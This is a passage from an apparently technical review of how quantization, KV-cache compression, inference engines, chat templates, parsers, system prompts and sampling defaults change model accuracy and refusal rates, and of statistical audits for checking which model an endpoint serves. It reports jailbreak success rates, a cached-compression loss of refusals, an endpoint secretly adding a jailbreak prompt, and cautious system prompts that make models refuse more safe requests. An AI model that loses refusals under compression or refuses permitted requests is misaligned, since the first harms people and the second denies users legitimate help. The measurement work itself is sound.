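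Two 4-bit copies of the same model contain different rounding errors if different software made them, so one can refuse less often than the original and the other more often. This would explain much of the disagreement between studies. Kadadekar's AWQ copy of Llama 3.2 3B refused harmful requests 23 percentage points less often than the baseline, but Kaya's AWQ copy of the same model showed no significant change on jailbreak prompts. The two studies also used different prompts, so the copies may not be the only reason for the difference. Q4_K_M had no significant effect on either model in Kaya's tests, which agrees with Kadadekar's results for that format.

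A host therefore can't predict the effect on refusals from the number of bits, and a quality check may not detect it. When Kaya added only half of the real rounding error to Llama, the probabilities it gave to harmless text hardly changed, but its rate of compliance with jailbreak prompts had already fallen by 5.8 points. Kaya recommends using 8 bits where memory allows and comparing each 4-bit copy directly with its original. This advice seems right, though the evidence comes from three small models and Kaya was the only human annotator.

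### Other measures of alignment

Agnihotri and colleagues tested more than refusals. The table gives their results for Qwen3-4B, in percent, with 300 questions for most of the tests.

| Test | BF16 | INT8 | AWQ (4-bit) | INT4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests fulfilled | 14.7 | 13.3 | 11.0 | 19.0 |
| Deceptive requests carried out | 42.7 | 47.0 | 45.3 | 53.7 |
| Moral judgement, correct | 68.2 | 70.0 | 65.0 | 62.9 |
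| Social bias questions, correct | 42.0 | 43.7 | 44.0 | 39.0 |
| Truthfulness questions, correct | 51.5 | 50.8 | 50.3 | 51.9 |

The 11-point rise in deception under INT4 is larger than sampling error would usually produce, but the 4-point rise in fulfilled unsafe requests could easily be chance. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that deception rose more because its test contains subtler, morally grey requests, which fits the idea that borderline decisions change first. AWQ and INT4 changed the rate of fulfilled unsafe requests in opposite directions, although both use 4 bits.

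Under INT4, the share of unsafe requests that the smaller Qwen3-1.7B fulfilled rose from 56.7% to 77.6%. But the share of its responses that were repetitive enough to count as incoherent also rose, from 3% to 42%. When asked for an insult, for example, it produced a loop of sentences about "insinuating". The judge appears to have counted some nonsense as compliance, so the rate is a poor measure of how much useful harmful content the model would provide. The share of programming problems it solved also fell, from 41% to 9%.

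### Compressing the key-value cache

Compressing the KV cache can affect refusals even when the weights stay at full precision. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, tested this effect on eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. They took the requests that each model refused with a 16-bit cache and measured what share it complied with after compression.

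| Model | Lost refusals |
|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 90.3% at 4 bits |
| Mistral-7B | 15.2% at 4 bits |
| Llama 3.1 | 1.7% at 3 bits, 58.1% at 2 bits |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.8% at 3 bits, 91.8% at 2 bits |

The Mistral result is the most worrying for a host because the standard check, perplexity, would not have revealed it. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, and Mistral's rose by only 3%. Qwen's collapse would have been obvious from the same check, since its perplexity had already risen 1,803-fold at 6 bits.

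Xu and colleagues explain the differences by where a model stores the information it uses to refuse. Each key or value vector has many positions, called channels, and a few hold much larger numbers than the rest. If all channels share one scale, the large numbers determine it and the small ones lose most of their detail, as the four weights did next to a weight of 7.0. In some models the refusal information is in the channels with small numbers, and giving each small group of channels its own scale restores many of the refusals. In other models it is in the channels with large numbers, and using more scales helps little.

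These experiments mostly simulated compression, but Xu and colleagues also tested the FP8 cache settings in vLLM, which hosts use. Qwen lost 30.3% of its refusals with the E5M2 version and 7.1% with the more precise E4M3. It lost only 0.2% under simulated 8-bit compression with evenly spaced values. The effect on safety can therefore differ considerably between 8-bit formats, and the reassuring results for 8-bit weights don't extend to an 8-bit cache. The measure ignores requests that a model newly refuses after compression, so the 7.1% may partly reflect changes in both directions. The 30.3% is probably too large to explain this way.

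### The same weights on five engines

*The Silent Hyperparameter* isolates the effect of the inference engine. It compares vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama with a reference, Hugging Face's transformers library, on five open-weight models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. Every engine loaded the same FP16 weights on the same type of GPU, used greedy decoding and handled one request at a time. The researchers applied the chat template themselves so that each engine would receive the same prompt, and they repeated every test with twelve seeds.

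The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school maths problems, for three of the models. The first is a distilled model, meaning DeepSeek trained a Qwen model to imitate its larger R1 reasoning model.

| Engine | DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| transformers (reference) | 78.5 | 84.2 | 90.8 |
| llama.cpp | 78.2 | 84.2 | 90.5 |
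| SGLang | 78.2 | 84.2 | 90.5 |
| vLLM | 78.3 | 83.9 | 90.5 |
| LMDeploy | 73.5 | 84.5 | 90.5 |
| Ollama | 61.9 | 74.3 | 90.8 |

The accuracy gap between the best and worst engines for the DeepSeek model is 16.6 points, the largest in the study. Ollama's final answers differed from the reference's on 27.4% of the questions, which is more than the accuracy gap because some answers changed from wrong to right or from one wrong answer to another. On GPQA, a set of 198 difficult science questions, the model's responses on Ollama were on average over 9,000 tokens shorter than the reference's.

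The authors then switched off suspected causes one at a time. Two defaults had the largest effects:

- Ollama added a hidden marker for the beginning of the text, even though the researchers had already formatted the prompt and told it to leave the prompt alone. Removing the marker raised the GSM8K score by 8.3 points for Llama and 7.4 for the DeepSeek model. LMDeploy also added one for the DeepSeek model, at a cost of 4.7 points.
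- Ollama applied a repetition penalty of 1.1, which makes tokens that have already appeared less likely. This is a bad setting for long calculations, which have to repeat numbers. Removing it raised the DeepSeek model's score by 11.7 points and Llama's by 1.7.

Users can correct both defaults once they know about them. On Ollama, the gains from correcting each one separately add up to slightly more than each model's gap to the reference, though the effect of correcting both together may not equal the sum. Without the extra marker, the DeepSeek model scored 78.2% on LMDeploy, the same as on llama.cpp and SGLang. The 16.6-point difference therefore comes mostly from the two defaults, and much less from differences in arithmetic. Neither default affected Qwen3 4B, because its template has no such marker and the penalty didn't change its score.

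The remaining causes are numerical and harder to remove. Several engines reuse stored calculations when a prompt starts with the same text as an earlier one, which changes the order of additions. LMDeploy breaks exact ties between tokens arbitrarily, while the reference always picks the token with the lowest ID. llama.cpp and Ollama keep more digits in some intermediate sums. The differences built up gradually across the model's layers rather than coming from any single layer.

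On GPQA, changing one of these features raised or lowered a score by up to 3.5 points, or seven questions. On the much larger GSM8K, the effect never exceeded about 1 point. Yuan and colleagues found a similar pattern for hardware and batch size, with the largest swings on small test sets. Effects of this size can still change the ranking of closely matched models.

The safety test used JailbreakBench, a standard set of adversarial prompts. The attack success rate for the DeepSeek model varied by 8.9 points between engines, while Llama 3.1 8B remained robust on all of them. On vLLM, attacks succeeded 51.8% of the time against the DeepSeek model and 2.0% against Llama. The DeepSeek model probably varied more because it had more borderline cases, where a small difference between engines could change whether an attack succeeded.

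The paper traced causes only on the maths and science tests, so it doesn't show whether the extra marker and the repetition penalty also produced the 8.9-point spread. If they did, careful testers could remove most of the spread. Either way, the choice of engine could not have changed which of the two models scored higher, because the gap between them is more than five times the spread.

### What deterministic inference fixes

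*The Token Not Taken* (2026) distinguishes three settings that people call "deterministic". A seed fixes the random draws. Deterministic routines give the same result for the same input in a batch of the same shape. Batch-invariant routines give the same result even when the batch changes, and Thinking Machines used them to get 1,000 identical answers about Feynman. A public endpoint needs all three to repeat a sampled answer exactly.

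Ordinary routines lack this last property because the order in which they add numbers depends on the batch size. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) gives an example from the code for attention, the step in which a model combines information from earlier tokens. Mixture-of-experts models send each token to a few of many sub-networks. *DiFR* (2025) notes that this choice of sub-networks can also depend on the other requests in the batch if each sub-network has a limited capacity.

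vLLM and SGLang now both offer batch-invariant inference, but it is expensive. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a case in which one user in a batch asked for a deterministic answer. The engine had to run the whole batch through the slower routines, and throughput fell by 56%, to about 415 tokens per second. The paper suggests this may be why people mostly use deterministic inference for debugging and verification. Developers also have to write and maintain a second set of routines for each kind of hardware.

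*CoRun* (2026) proposes an approach with less overhead. Most of the fast routines it examined give a token the same result at any position in a batch, as long as the batch's shape stays the same. A server can therefore pad batches to a constant shape and keep using most of its fast routines. It still has to stop splitting sums in attention and replace the few routines whose results depend on a token's position.

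Determinism makes results repeatable only within one set-up. DiFR points out that batch-invariant routines give identical results when the model, the software and the type of chip all stay the same. They don't make outputs match between vLLM and SGLang or between GPU designs. They also don't undo quantization or correct a bad default, so if rounding errors in a deterministic 4-bit endpoint turn a refusal into compliance, the endpoint will comply every time it gets that request.

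Repeatable results can also look more trustworthy than they are. In the engine experiment, the DeepSeek model's maths score was 61.87% on Ollama and 78.47% on the reference, with a standard deviation of zero across the twelve seeds on both. A researcher who used only one of them would have reported its score with no visible uncertainty.

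## Chat templates, tool-call parsing and sampling settings

In the comparison of inference engines, the researchers formatted every prompt themselves, but one stray marker still lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on a maths test by eight points. Users of a hosted endpoint usually don't control the formatting. The host's software formats their messages, converts the model's output into a structured reply and fills in any settings they left out.

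### How a conversation becomes a token sequence

The chat template marks each message with its role, such as system, user or assistant. A request may also offer tools, which are functions such as web search that the model can ask the software to run. The template writes out each tool's name and parameters, along with any earlier tool calls and results. For reasoning models, it also determines whether the model sees its reasoning from earlier turns, which some templates drop to save space.

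The table shows the sequence that results when a user asks about the weather and the request includes one tool. The first version is correct, and the second has one fault.

| Part of the sequence | Correct | Faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Tools marker, `get_weather(city)`, end marker | The same |
| Question | User marker, "What is the weather in Oslo?", end marker | The same |
| Start of the reply | Assistant marker | Nothing |

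In training, the model learned to answer, refuse or call a tool after the assistant marker. If the prompt lacks that marker, the model may continue the user's message instead.

The fault could affect refusals in particular. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found that safety training mostly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens of a reply, where phrases like "I cannot" appear. Those tokens come directly after the assistant marker. The paper didn't test missing markers, so the effect on refusals is a plausible inference.

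A template can also add text that was not in the request. *Mood Matters* (2026) lists recommended system prompts for three model families. The Qwen 2.5 prompt identifies the model as Qwen, a helpful assistant created by Alibaba Cloud, while the Tulu 3 prompt describes the model as "helpful and harmless". Qwen 2.5's default template inserts its prompt whenever a request has no system message, but a host's modified template may not. The same request can therefore produce different input to the same weights at two endpoints, and a researcher who reports using no system prompt may have used one unknowingly.

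### Debugging Kimi K2 on vLLM

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how a developer tried to match the tool-calling results of Moonshot AI's own API by running the open weights of Kimi K2 on vLLM. The test was Moonshot's public set of about 4,000 requests. Moonshot's API produced 1,286 valid tool calls and no invalid ones. The developer's first run, with version 0.11.0 of vLLM and the September 2025 release of Kimi K2, produced 218 valid calls.

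Most of the failures came from a missing assistant marker, as in the example above, so the model continued the conversation in plain text instead of starting a reply. To find the cause, the developer applied the template separately and sent the finished text to a lower-level vLLM endpoint that does no formatting, and most of the failures disappeared. Kimi's template code adds the marker only if the engine passes it a particular option. For security reasons, vLLM passes only options that the code explicitly declares. Kimi's code accepted this one through a catch-all, so vLLM dropped it without an error message. Moonshot fixed this by declaring the option in the model's files.

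Another fault affected conversations that already contained tool calls. When an assistant message only calls a tool, its content is an empty string. vLLM converted that string into a list containing one empty piece of text. The template was written for strings, so it copied the list's programming notation into the prompt. Moonshot revised the template to handle both strings and lists.

The remaining fault was in the parser, the code that finds tool calls in the model's output. Kimi K2 gives each call an ID such as `functions.search:2`, and vLLM's parser split the ID at the full stop to find the function's name. The model sometimes wrote only `search:2`, which caused the parser to raise an error and discard the call, even though it named a function and included arguments. The model tended to omit `functions.` when the conversation included older IDs in another system's format. Moonshot's API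 rewrites those IDs before the model sees them, and its engineers advised other hosts to do the same.

| | Moonshot's API | vLLM, first run | vLLM, after the fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls attempted | 1,286 | 248 | 1,325 |
| Invalid calls | 0 | 30 | 318 |
| Valid calls | 1,286 | 218 | 1,007 |

(The post's text gives slightly different results for the last run, 971 valid calls and 316 errors.)

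The number of valid calls more than quadrupled, but the share of attempted calls that were valid fell from 88% to 76%. Someone who reported only that share would have concluded that the fixes made the model worse. vLLM recommends template versions later than commit `94a4053` for the September release and `0102674` for the original Kimi K2. A result labeled "Kimi K2 on vLLM" is therefore hard to interpret without the template's revision.

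Many of the remaining errors were calls to tools that the current request didn't offer, such as an image generator mentioned earlier in the conversation. Moonshot's API prevents these with a component called the Enforcer, which stops the model from generating the name of any tool the request doesn't offer. vLLM had no equivalent at the time. Moonshot's perfect score therefore depended on the software around the model as well as the weights.

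### When the parser loses a tool call

Models mark tool calls in different ways, so an engine needs a parser that matches the model. In vLLM the operator has to choose the parser, and Red Hat's *vllm server usage server arguments* lists the default as none. If the parser is missing or doesn't recognise a call, the user may get plain text or an empty reply, which looks as if the model never called the tool.

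Benchmarks can make the same mistake. *ToolFailBench* (2026) assigns the label "Tool-Skip" whenever a model doesn't produce a valid, executed call. That would include the discarded `search:2` call, even though the model tried to use the tool. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) instead classifies errors from the raw output and counts a call as omitted only after several parser variants have failed to find one.

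Formatting can account for most of the failures in a test. *Beyond Fluent Generation* (2026) tested tool calling in models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, and 588 of the 658 failures occurred because the evaluator couldn't recover valid JSON. With greedy decoding, Qwen2.5-1.5B failed all 20 weather requests. The outputs showed that the cause was broken formatting, not a general inability to copy the right values. With random sampling, the success rate on the same requests was 70%. The model itself wrote the faulty output, so this was a real weakness, but a much narrower one than a score of 0% suggests.

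A parser that loses a tool call can make a model look safer in a test than it is. If an agent tries to delete files that it should leave alone and the parser discards the call, a test that checks only for damage will record safe behaviour. A tester can detect this by saving the model's raw output.

### System prompts and willingness to refuse

*Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) reports preliminary experiments in which changing only the system prompt substantially raised or lowered a model's refusal rate. A higher rate could mean that the model had become better at recognising harmful requests, or just that it refused more requests of every kind.

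Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separated these possibilities with signal detection theory, a method that psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty. It combines the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses, $H$, with the share of safe requests that it refuses, $FA$ (for "false alarms"):

$$d' = z(H) - z(FA), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(FA)]$$

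The function $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Discriminability, $d'$, measures how well refusals separate unsafe requests from safe ones. The criterion, $c$, measures response bias, and a lower value means the model refuses more readily.

Suppose a model refuses 84% of unsafe requests and 16% of safe ones, which gives a $d'$ of 2 and a $c$ of 0. With a more cautious system prompt, it refuses 93% and 31%. Its $d'$ is still 2, but $c$ has fallen to −0.5. Someone who tested only unsafe requests would conclude that the model had become safer and miss that it now refused nearly twice as many safe requests.

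Gupta and Tanwisuth wrote 72 system prompts with eight purposes, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests or asking for clarification. The prompts for each purpose had three levels of clarity: a vague instruction, explicit conditions, and explicit conditions with a rule for uncertain cases. Ten open-weight models received the same 850 requests, 600 unsafe and 250 safe, under every prompt. Because of cost, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro received only 28 to 30 of them.

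The table shows how strongly each factor affected the two measures. The figures are partial eta squared, the share of variation that a factor explains once the other factors are accounted for.

| Factor | Discriminability | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.914 | 0.942 |
| Purpose of the system prompt | 0.080 | 0.286 |
| Clarity of the system prompt | 0.014 (not significant) | 0.188 |

All 13 models were more willing to refuse under the prompts about refusing than under those about answering directly. The average criterion was 0.302 with the refusal prompts and 0.553 with the direct-answer prompts. For a model with a $d'$ of 2.4, close to the average, this difference would mean refusing about 82% of unsafe requests instead of 74%, and 7% of safe ones instead of 4%. Clearer instructions also made models more willing to refuse, but did not reliably improve their ability to tell unsafe requests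 from safe ones.

An eight-point gap is enough to reverse the ranking of two similar models, so a system prompt added by one provider could determine which model looks safer. Including safe requests in the test makes such differences much easier to recognise.

The comparison between models is less reliable than the comparison between prompts. Gemini had the highest $d'$, 4.08, but this is based on only a few dozen requests. The two DeepSeek reasoning models had the lowest values, 1.18 and 0.98, and the 512-token limit may have cut off some of their replies before they reached an answer. A small model labelled the responses without seeing the requests, and a human rater agreed with the final labels on only 72 of 105 responses, though most disagreements were over replies that offered safe alternatives. The labels matched on 18 of the 21 responses that the rater called refusals, the category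 that matters most for this analysis.

### Template changes and unsafe answers

Qwen3's chat template has a switch that turns the model's written-out reasoning on or off without changing the weights. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) used this switch to test whether reasoning makes answers safer. They kept the token limit and numerical precision the same in both modes and had a Claude model judge the final answers.

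| Model | Unsafe answers, thinking off | Unsafe answers, thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 47.1% | 52.8% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 31.7% | 40.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 16.4% | 18.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 18.3% | 20.0% |

The unsafe rate rose at all four sizes, although the increase for the 8B model narrowly missed statistical significance. When Latif and colleagues also counted unsafe content in the reasoning itself, the increases ranged from 5.2 to 13.4 points. Two hosts that set this switch differently could therefore produce different safety results for the same model. The evidence covers only small models with one response per prompt, and the 4B and 8B models were 4-bit copies.

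Other studies changed the template used in fine-tuning, with mixed results. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024) trained Llama 2 7B Chat on maths problems using five templates. Safety declined with all of them, but chat templates were generally safer than plain-text ones. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026), fine-tuning a 2-billion-parameter model with a chat template raised the success rate of attacks from 16.0% to 53.2% on one test and from 11.6% to 13.3% on another. Fine-tuning without the chat template raised the rates to 28.7% and 20.4%, so the safer format depended on the test. These experiments changed the weights as well as the format, so they are weak evidence of what happens when a host changes the template of a finished model.

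### Refusals under different seeds and temperatures

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) measured how often chance alone changes whether a model refuses a request. The study first appeared in December 2025, and the figures here come from the October 2026 revision. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to four models at four temperatures, with five random seeds at each temperature, so every model answered every request 20 times. Claude 3.5 Haiku then labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

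The table gives the percentage of requests whose label changed at least once and the percentage that Larsen classed as unstable because fewer than 16 of the 20 labels agreed.

| Model | Changed in 20 runs | Changed in 5 runs at temperature 0 | Changed in 5 runs at temperature 1 | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.4 | 4.9 | 12.6 | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3 | 5.1 | 23.6 | 10.4 |
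| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3 | 9.2 | 22.8 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 27.7 | 12.0 | 18.4 | 11.8 |

The average across the four models was 24.9%, but many of these changes were between refusal and partial compliance. The average fell to 17.8% when partial compliance counted as compliance and to 11.4% when it counted as refusal. Some changes came from the judge because, at temperature zero, it gave mixed labels to nine Qwen 2.5 requests even though all five responses to each were identical. Copyright was the least stable subject, with 89.3% of 112 requests classed as unstable, while none of the 15 requests about self-harm were. Much of the instability therefore concerned requests where it is debatable whether the model should refuse.

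Larsen concludes that testing each prompt once is unreliable. For Llama, a single response matched the majority label 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Larsen recommends one sample per prompt with greedy decoding, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones.

This advice is useful for finding out how a model handles a particular request. It matters less for the overall refusal rate on a large test, because changes in opposite directions partly cancel out. Across all temperatures, a single Llama response differed from the majority label 7.5% of the time. If those differences are independent, the refusal rate on 876 requests would have a standard error of less than 1 percentage point. Larsen's warning that different seeds could lead evaluators to contradictory conclusions therefore applies mainly to small tests and close comparisons. Latif and colleagues likewise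 found that the unsafe rate of one OLMo 3 model stayed broadly stable up to temperature 1.

### Undeclared defaults

When a user leaves out a sampling setting, the host's software has to supply one. Modular, which makes an inference engine, describes a common order of priority: the user's value, then the value in the model's configuration file, then the engine's own default. vLLM also uses the model developer's configuration file unless an operator sets it to use vLLM's own defaults.

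Sampling settings can differ a lot. *Mood Matters* lists a recommended temperature of 0.6 and top-p of 0.9 for Llama 3, and a temperature of 0.7 and top-p of 0.8 for Qwen 2.5. Its fallback for models without recommendations is 1.0 for both settings. If one host follows the developer's file and another uses a temperature of 1.0, the second will give more variable answers to the same request. In Larsen's tests, Llama's labels changed on 17.2% of requests at a temperature of 0.7 and 23.6% at 1.0.

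A default can also cancel a setting the user chose. In a vLLM bug report (2025), developers found that random sampling had stopped working for Qwen2.5-VL, a model that reads both images and text. The engine had started to apply the model's configuration file, which set top-k to 1 and top-p to 0.001. With those values only the most likely token remains, so raising the temperature has no effect. vLLM applied the file only when it ran as an online server, so the same weights and engine could still give varied answers in an offline test.

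Microsoft's Azure had a similar problem with its reasoning effort setting. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) discusses a test of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on competition maths at high reasoning effort. Several hosts scored 93.3%, but Azure scored 80.0%. A Microsoft employee explained that Azure was running an old version of vLLM that ignored the effort setting, so every request ran at medium. After the fix, Azure also scored 93.3%. The test didn't measure refusals, but the Qwen3 results suggest that a change in how much a model reasons could affect those too.

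Limits on output length matter most for reasoning models, because they can reach the limit before giving an answer. *Mood Matters* capped replies at 300 tokens, and Larsen capped them at 512. If a reply contains no final answer, the tester has to decide how to count it. Latif and colleagues faced this choice with VibeThinker-3B, which gave a final answer to only 63.8% of the 1,200 prompts in one safety test. Of those answers, 18.3% were unsafe. Counting the missing answers as safe would have lowered the rate to 11.7%, although the model hadn't refused any of those requests.

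## Statistical tests of whether an endpoint serves the expected model

Even without seeing an endpoint's template, number precision or sampling settings, users can collect answers from it and from a source they trust, and test whether the two sets differ by more than chance. Suppose the trusted source gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability $P(y \mid x)$, and the endpoint gives it with probability $Q(y \mid x)$. The test starts from the null hypothesis that

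$$P(y \mid x) = Q(y \mid x) \quad \text{for every prompt tested}$$

and rejects it if the collected answers would be very unlikely under that assumption. Statisticians call this a two-sample test.

The tester takes $P$ from a reference deployment when checking a provider that hosts an open-weight model, or from the endpoint's own earlier answers when checking whether the endpoint has changed.

A test's false-alarm rate is how often it reports a difference when none exists, and testers usually set it at 5% or 1%. Its power is how often it detects a real difference. Power grows with the size of the difference and the number of answers, so if power was low, finding no difference is weak evidence that none exists.

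### Repeated benchmarks

The simplest check is to ask the same questions every day and see whether the score changes. The DailyBench project did this in 2025, running a version of the HELM Lite benchmark on five models four times a day. It cost $5 a day and, according to Chauvin and colleagues, ended after 40 days because of the expense.

LiveNerf, a current tracker, asks Claude Opus 5.5 the same 78 hard questions every day through Claude Code. It also tests a control model, which helps to distinguish a change in Opus from a problem in the test set-up. LiveNerf had found no change up to October 23, 2026, according to techtrenches.dev. The next day Thariq Shihipar, who had just announced that he was leaving Anthropic's Claude Code team, asked on social media whether Opus 5.5 had become "dumber". His post had more than 900,000 views by the following afternoon, but LiveNerf had no reading yet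 for that period.

If a model gets about half of LiveNerf's 78 daily questions right, the standard error from sampling can be as large as 5.7 percentage points, so a five-point drop on one day is weak evidence that the model changed. Averaging over 30 days would reduce the error to about 1 point but would hide a fault that lasted only a day or two. LiveNerf lists eight answers in its key that look wrong and 30 ambiguous questions, and reruns the analysis without them. The tracker also fixes the effort setting, so it would have missed the lower default that Anthropic introduced in Claude Code in March.

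Benchmarks mark each answer only as right or wrong, so the score can stay steady while many answers change, as happened with GPT-3.5 on the medical exam. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) instead measured features of the text, such as emotional tone and variety of vocabulary. They had five older OpenAI models each write 2,000 fictional reviews, along with news stories and tweets. For each feature, they used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare two models' whole distributions, not just their averages.

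Measuring many features makes false alarms more likely. A tester who checks 20 independent features at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction, which Dima and colleagues use, divides the level by the number of tests, so each of the 20 features would be tested at the 0.25% level. Their method could tell the models apart, but the models ranged from the small Ada to a version of GPT-3.5, and most silent updates are probably much smaller than the differences between those models.

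### Comparing whole answers

Model Equality Testing, the method that Gao and colleagues used on the Llama endpoints, compares the endpoint's answers directly with the reference answers and doesn't require knowing which are correct. It measures how similar the answers are within each set and between the two sets. If both sets come from the same distribution, an answer from the endpoint should resemble the reference answers as closely as the reference answers resemble one another.

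The measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

$$\mathrm{MMD} = \mathbb{E}[k(y_P, y_P')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y_Q, y_Q')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y_P, y_Q)]$$

Here $y_P$ and $y_P'$ are two reference answers to the same prompt, $y_Q$ and $y_Q'$ are two answers from the endpoint, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over all such pairs. The function $k$, called a kernel, scores how similar two answers are. The Hamming kernel counts the positions at which they have the same token:

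$$k(y, y') = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \mathbf{1}\{y_i = y_i'\}$$

Suppose the reference gives the answers "the red car" and "the red bus", and the endpoint gives "the blue car" and "the blue van". The two reference answers match at two positions, as do the two endpoint answers. The four pairs that combine a reference answer with an endpoint answer match at 2, 1, 1 and 1 positions, an average of 1.25. The estimated MMD is therefore 2 + 2 − 2 × 1.25 = 1.5. The estimate would be 0 if those four pairs also matched at two positions on average.

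To find out whether 1.5 is large, the tester can use a permutation test. The tester pools the answers, then repeatedly splits them at random into two new sets and recalculates the MMD. The p-value is the share of these splits that give an MMD at least as large as the original. Four answers can be split into two pairs in only three ways, and the original split gives the highest MMD. The p-value is therefore one in three, and the tester would need many more answers to reject the hypothesis that both sets come from the same distribution.

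Gao and colleagues also tried stricter kernels. One treats two answers as similar only if they are identical, which in principle can detect any difference. But long answers at temperature 1 almost never repeat word for word, so a small sample often contains no matches to count. The Hamming kernel can't detect every possible difference, but it had the highest power with few samples.

The main experiment used 25 prompts, each asking a model to continue a Wikipedia excerpt for up to 50 tokens. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the median power was 77.4% across models the researchers had quantized or watermarked (given a hidden statistical pattern that identifies their text). Power was much lower when the only change was using 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers. The test had more than 50% power to detect fine-tuning of Llama 3 8B after 42 steps, even when the fine-tuning data was code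 and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

In the audit of 31 commercial endpoints, an endpoint failed only if its answers differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions of Meta's weights at the 1% significance level in at least half of ten repeated tests. Eleven endpoints failed, including all four of Perplexity's and three of Amazon Bedrock's four. Every endpoint at Azure, Deepinfra, Anyscale and Together AI passed. Each test cost at most $0.93.

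Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Its answers were also less varied. Given the start of an entry about a book of interviews, it repeatedly named the same publisher and year, St. Martin's Press, 1988, while the reference model gave different details each time. Perplexity may have used a lower temperature than the one requested, but the test can't confirm this.

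Together AI passed every test, although it was one of only two providers that disclosed changes likely to affect the output. It disclosed quantization, so either the tested endpoints weren't quantized or the test missed it. Percy Liang, one of the paper's three authors, co-founded Together AI. The paper discloses this and says that no audited provider saw the results before publication. Its code and a million model outputs are public, so others can check how the test performs.

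### Ranking each answer against the reference

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the endpoint. The tester runs the open-weight reference model locally and generates 100 answers to the same prompt. Each answer, local or remote, is scored by the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks. The reference model's most likely token at each position has rank 1, the next most likely has rank 2, and so on, so an answer made up entirely of rank 1 tokens scores 0.

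The tester then finds where the endpoint's answer falls among the 100 local ones. If the answer scores higher than 83 of them and ties with 4, the test draws a random position between 0.83 and 0.87. If both sources run the same model, the positions across many prompts should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Positions clustered near 1 would mean the endpoint often returns words to which the reference model assigns low probability.

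The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how uneven the positions are. With the $n$ positions sorted from lowest to highest, it compares each one, $r_i$, with the place $m_i = (i - 0.5)/n$ where it would fall if all of them were evenly spread:

$$\omega^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (r_i - m_i)^2 + \frac{1}{12n}$$

Four evenly spread positions (0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875) give the lowest possible value, 0.02, while four bunched positions (0.80, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95) give 0.78.

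The rank test is harder for a provider to recognise than Model Equality Testing because it can use ordinary user questions, each sent once. It was also better at detecting an endpoint that used a different model for only some requests. Zhu and colleagues varied the share of those requests from 0% to 100% and averaged each test's statistical power. For 4-bit copies of three models, the average was 39% to 64% for the rank test and 21% to 63% for MMD, the test used in Model Equality Testing. When the endpoint secretly added a jailbreak prompt, the average was 86% to 90% for the rank test and 75% to 82% for MMD.

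Neither test could reliably detect 8-bit copies, but 8-bit weights changed refusal rates little in the studies that measured them. For safety research, a bigger limitation is that the rank test needs the model's weights, so it can't check closed models.

Zhu and colleagues also ran both tests on live endpoints. Both tests showed a difference between a local copy of Llama 3.2 3B and the versions at Nebius and Novita, but their results differed for Mistral 7B on Hugging Face's inference service. MMD rejected it in every trial, while the rank test rejected it in 18.8% of trials. The cause was a missing space at the start of each answer. The Hamming kernel compares text position by position, so the missing space shifted every later character and made nearly identical answers look very different. After the researchers restored the space, MMD's rejection rate fell to 21.1%. If they had used only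 MMD, they might have concluded that the host was serving a different model.

### Tracking log probabilities

All of these tests have to infer probabilities from a sample of text. Some endpoints report probabilities directly as logprobs, which makes a far cheaper test possible. In the logprob tracking method of Chauvin and colleagues, the tester sends the single letter "x" and requests one token of output, together with the logprobs of the likeliest first tokens. Since these fluctuate slightly from one request to the next, the tester repeats the request $N$ times in each period and averages the results. The test statistic is the average absolute change across tokens:

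$$S = \frac{1}{n_{\text{tok}}} \sum_{i=1}^{n_{\text{tok}}} \left| \bar{a}_i^{(1)} - \bar{a}_i^{(2)} \right|$$

Here $\bar{a}_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar{a}_i^{(2)}$ are the mean logprobs of token $i$ in the first and second periods, and $n_{\text{tok}}$ is the number of different tokens seen. If a token is missing from one of the returned lists, the method gives it the lowest logprob on that list.

Suppose an endpoint returns only two tokens, whose mean logprobs move from −0.20 to −0.35 and from −1.90 to −1.60.

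| | First period | Second period | Absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token A, mean logprob | −0.20 | −0.35 | 0.15 |
| Token B, mean logprob | −1.90 | −1.60 | 0.30 |

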